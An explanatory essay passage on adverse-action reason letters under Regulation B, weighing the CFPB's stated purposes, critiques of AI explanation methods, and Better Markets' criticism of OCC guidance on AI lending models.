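In its 2022 circular, the CFPB gave two main purposes for requiring reasons: to discourage discrimination, and to educate applicants so that they can improve their credit or correct a lender's mistake. A letter can comply with Regulation B and contain true reasons without serving the second purpose. In one of the CFPB's examples, a lender must disclose "age of automobile" if it was an actual reason, even if the applicant can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. A reason such as "length of residence" doesn't tell her how many years would be enough, and she can only increase it by waiting.

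*The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a post on the blog SmarterArticles, makes a similar complaint about Europe. It reports that a Polish legal scholar calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", and that three German researchers found the most popular explanation methods can't show whether a decision was wrong.

The complaint is fair, but a reason that Maria can't act on may still be useful to her. If the letter lists late payments and she has never paid late, she has found an error in her file. If it lists the age of her car, she can argue that lenders shouldn't use it. A counterfactual is better for someone who wants to apply again next year, but it doesn't show whether the lender's criteria are fair. Regulators could require both the reasons and a counterfactual without making the letter much longer.

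Some critics are more concerned about enforcement. In November 2026, the advocacy group Better Markets criticized a new AI framework from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The group said the framework ignores the risk that AI models will reject creditworthy people without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). Better Markets wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse AI credit decision and independent audits of lending models. Refused applicants already have a right to reasons under Regulation B, so the audits would probably change more than the guarantee. Even if Maria's letter is short and clear, she can't tell from it whether the reasons it gives are the ones the model used.
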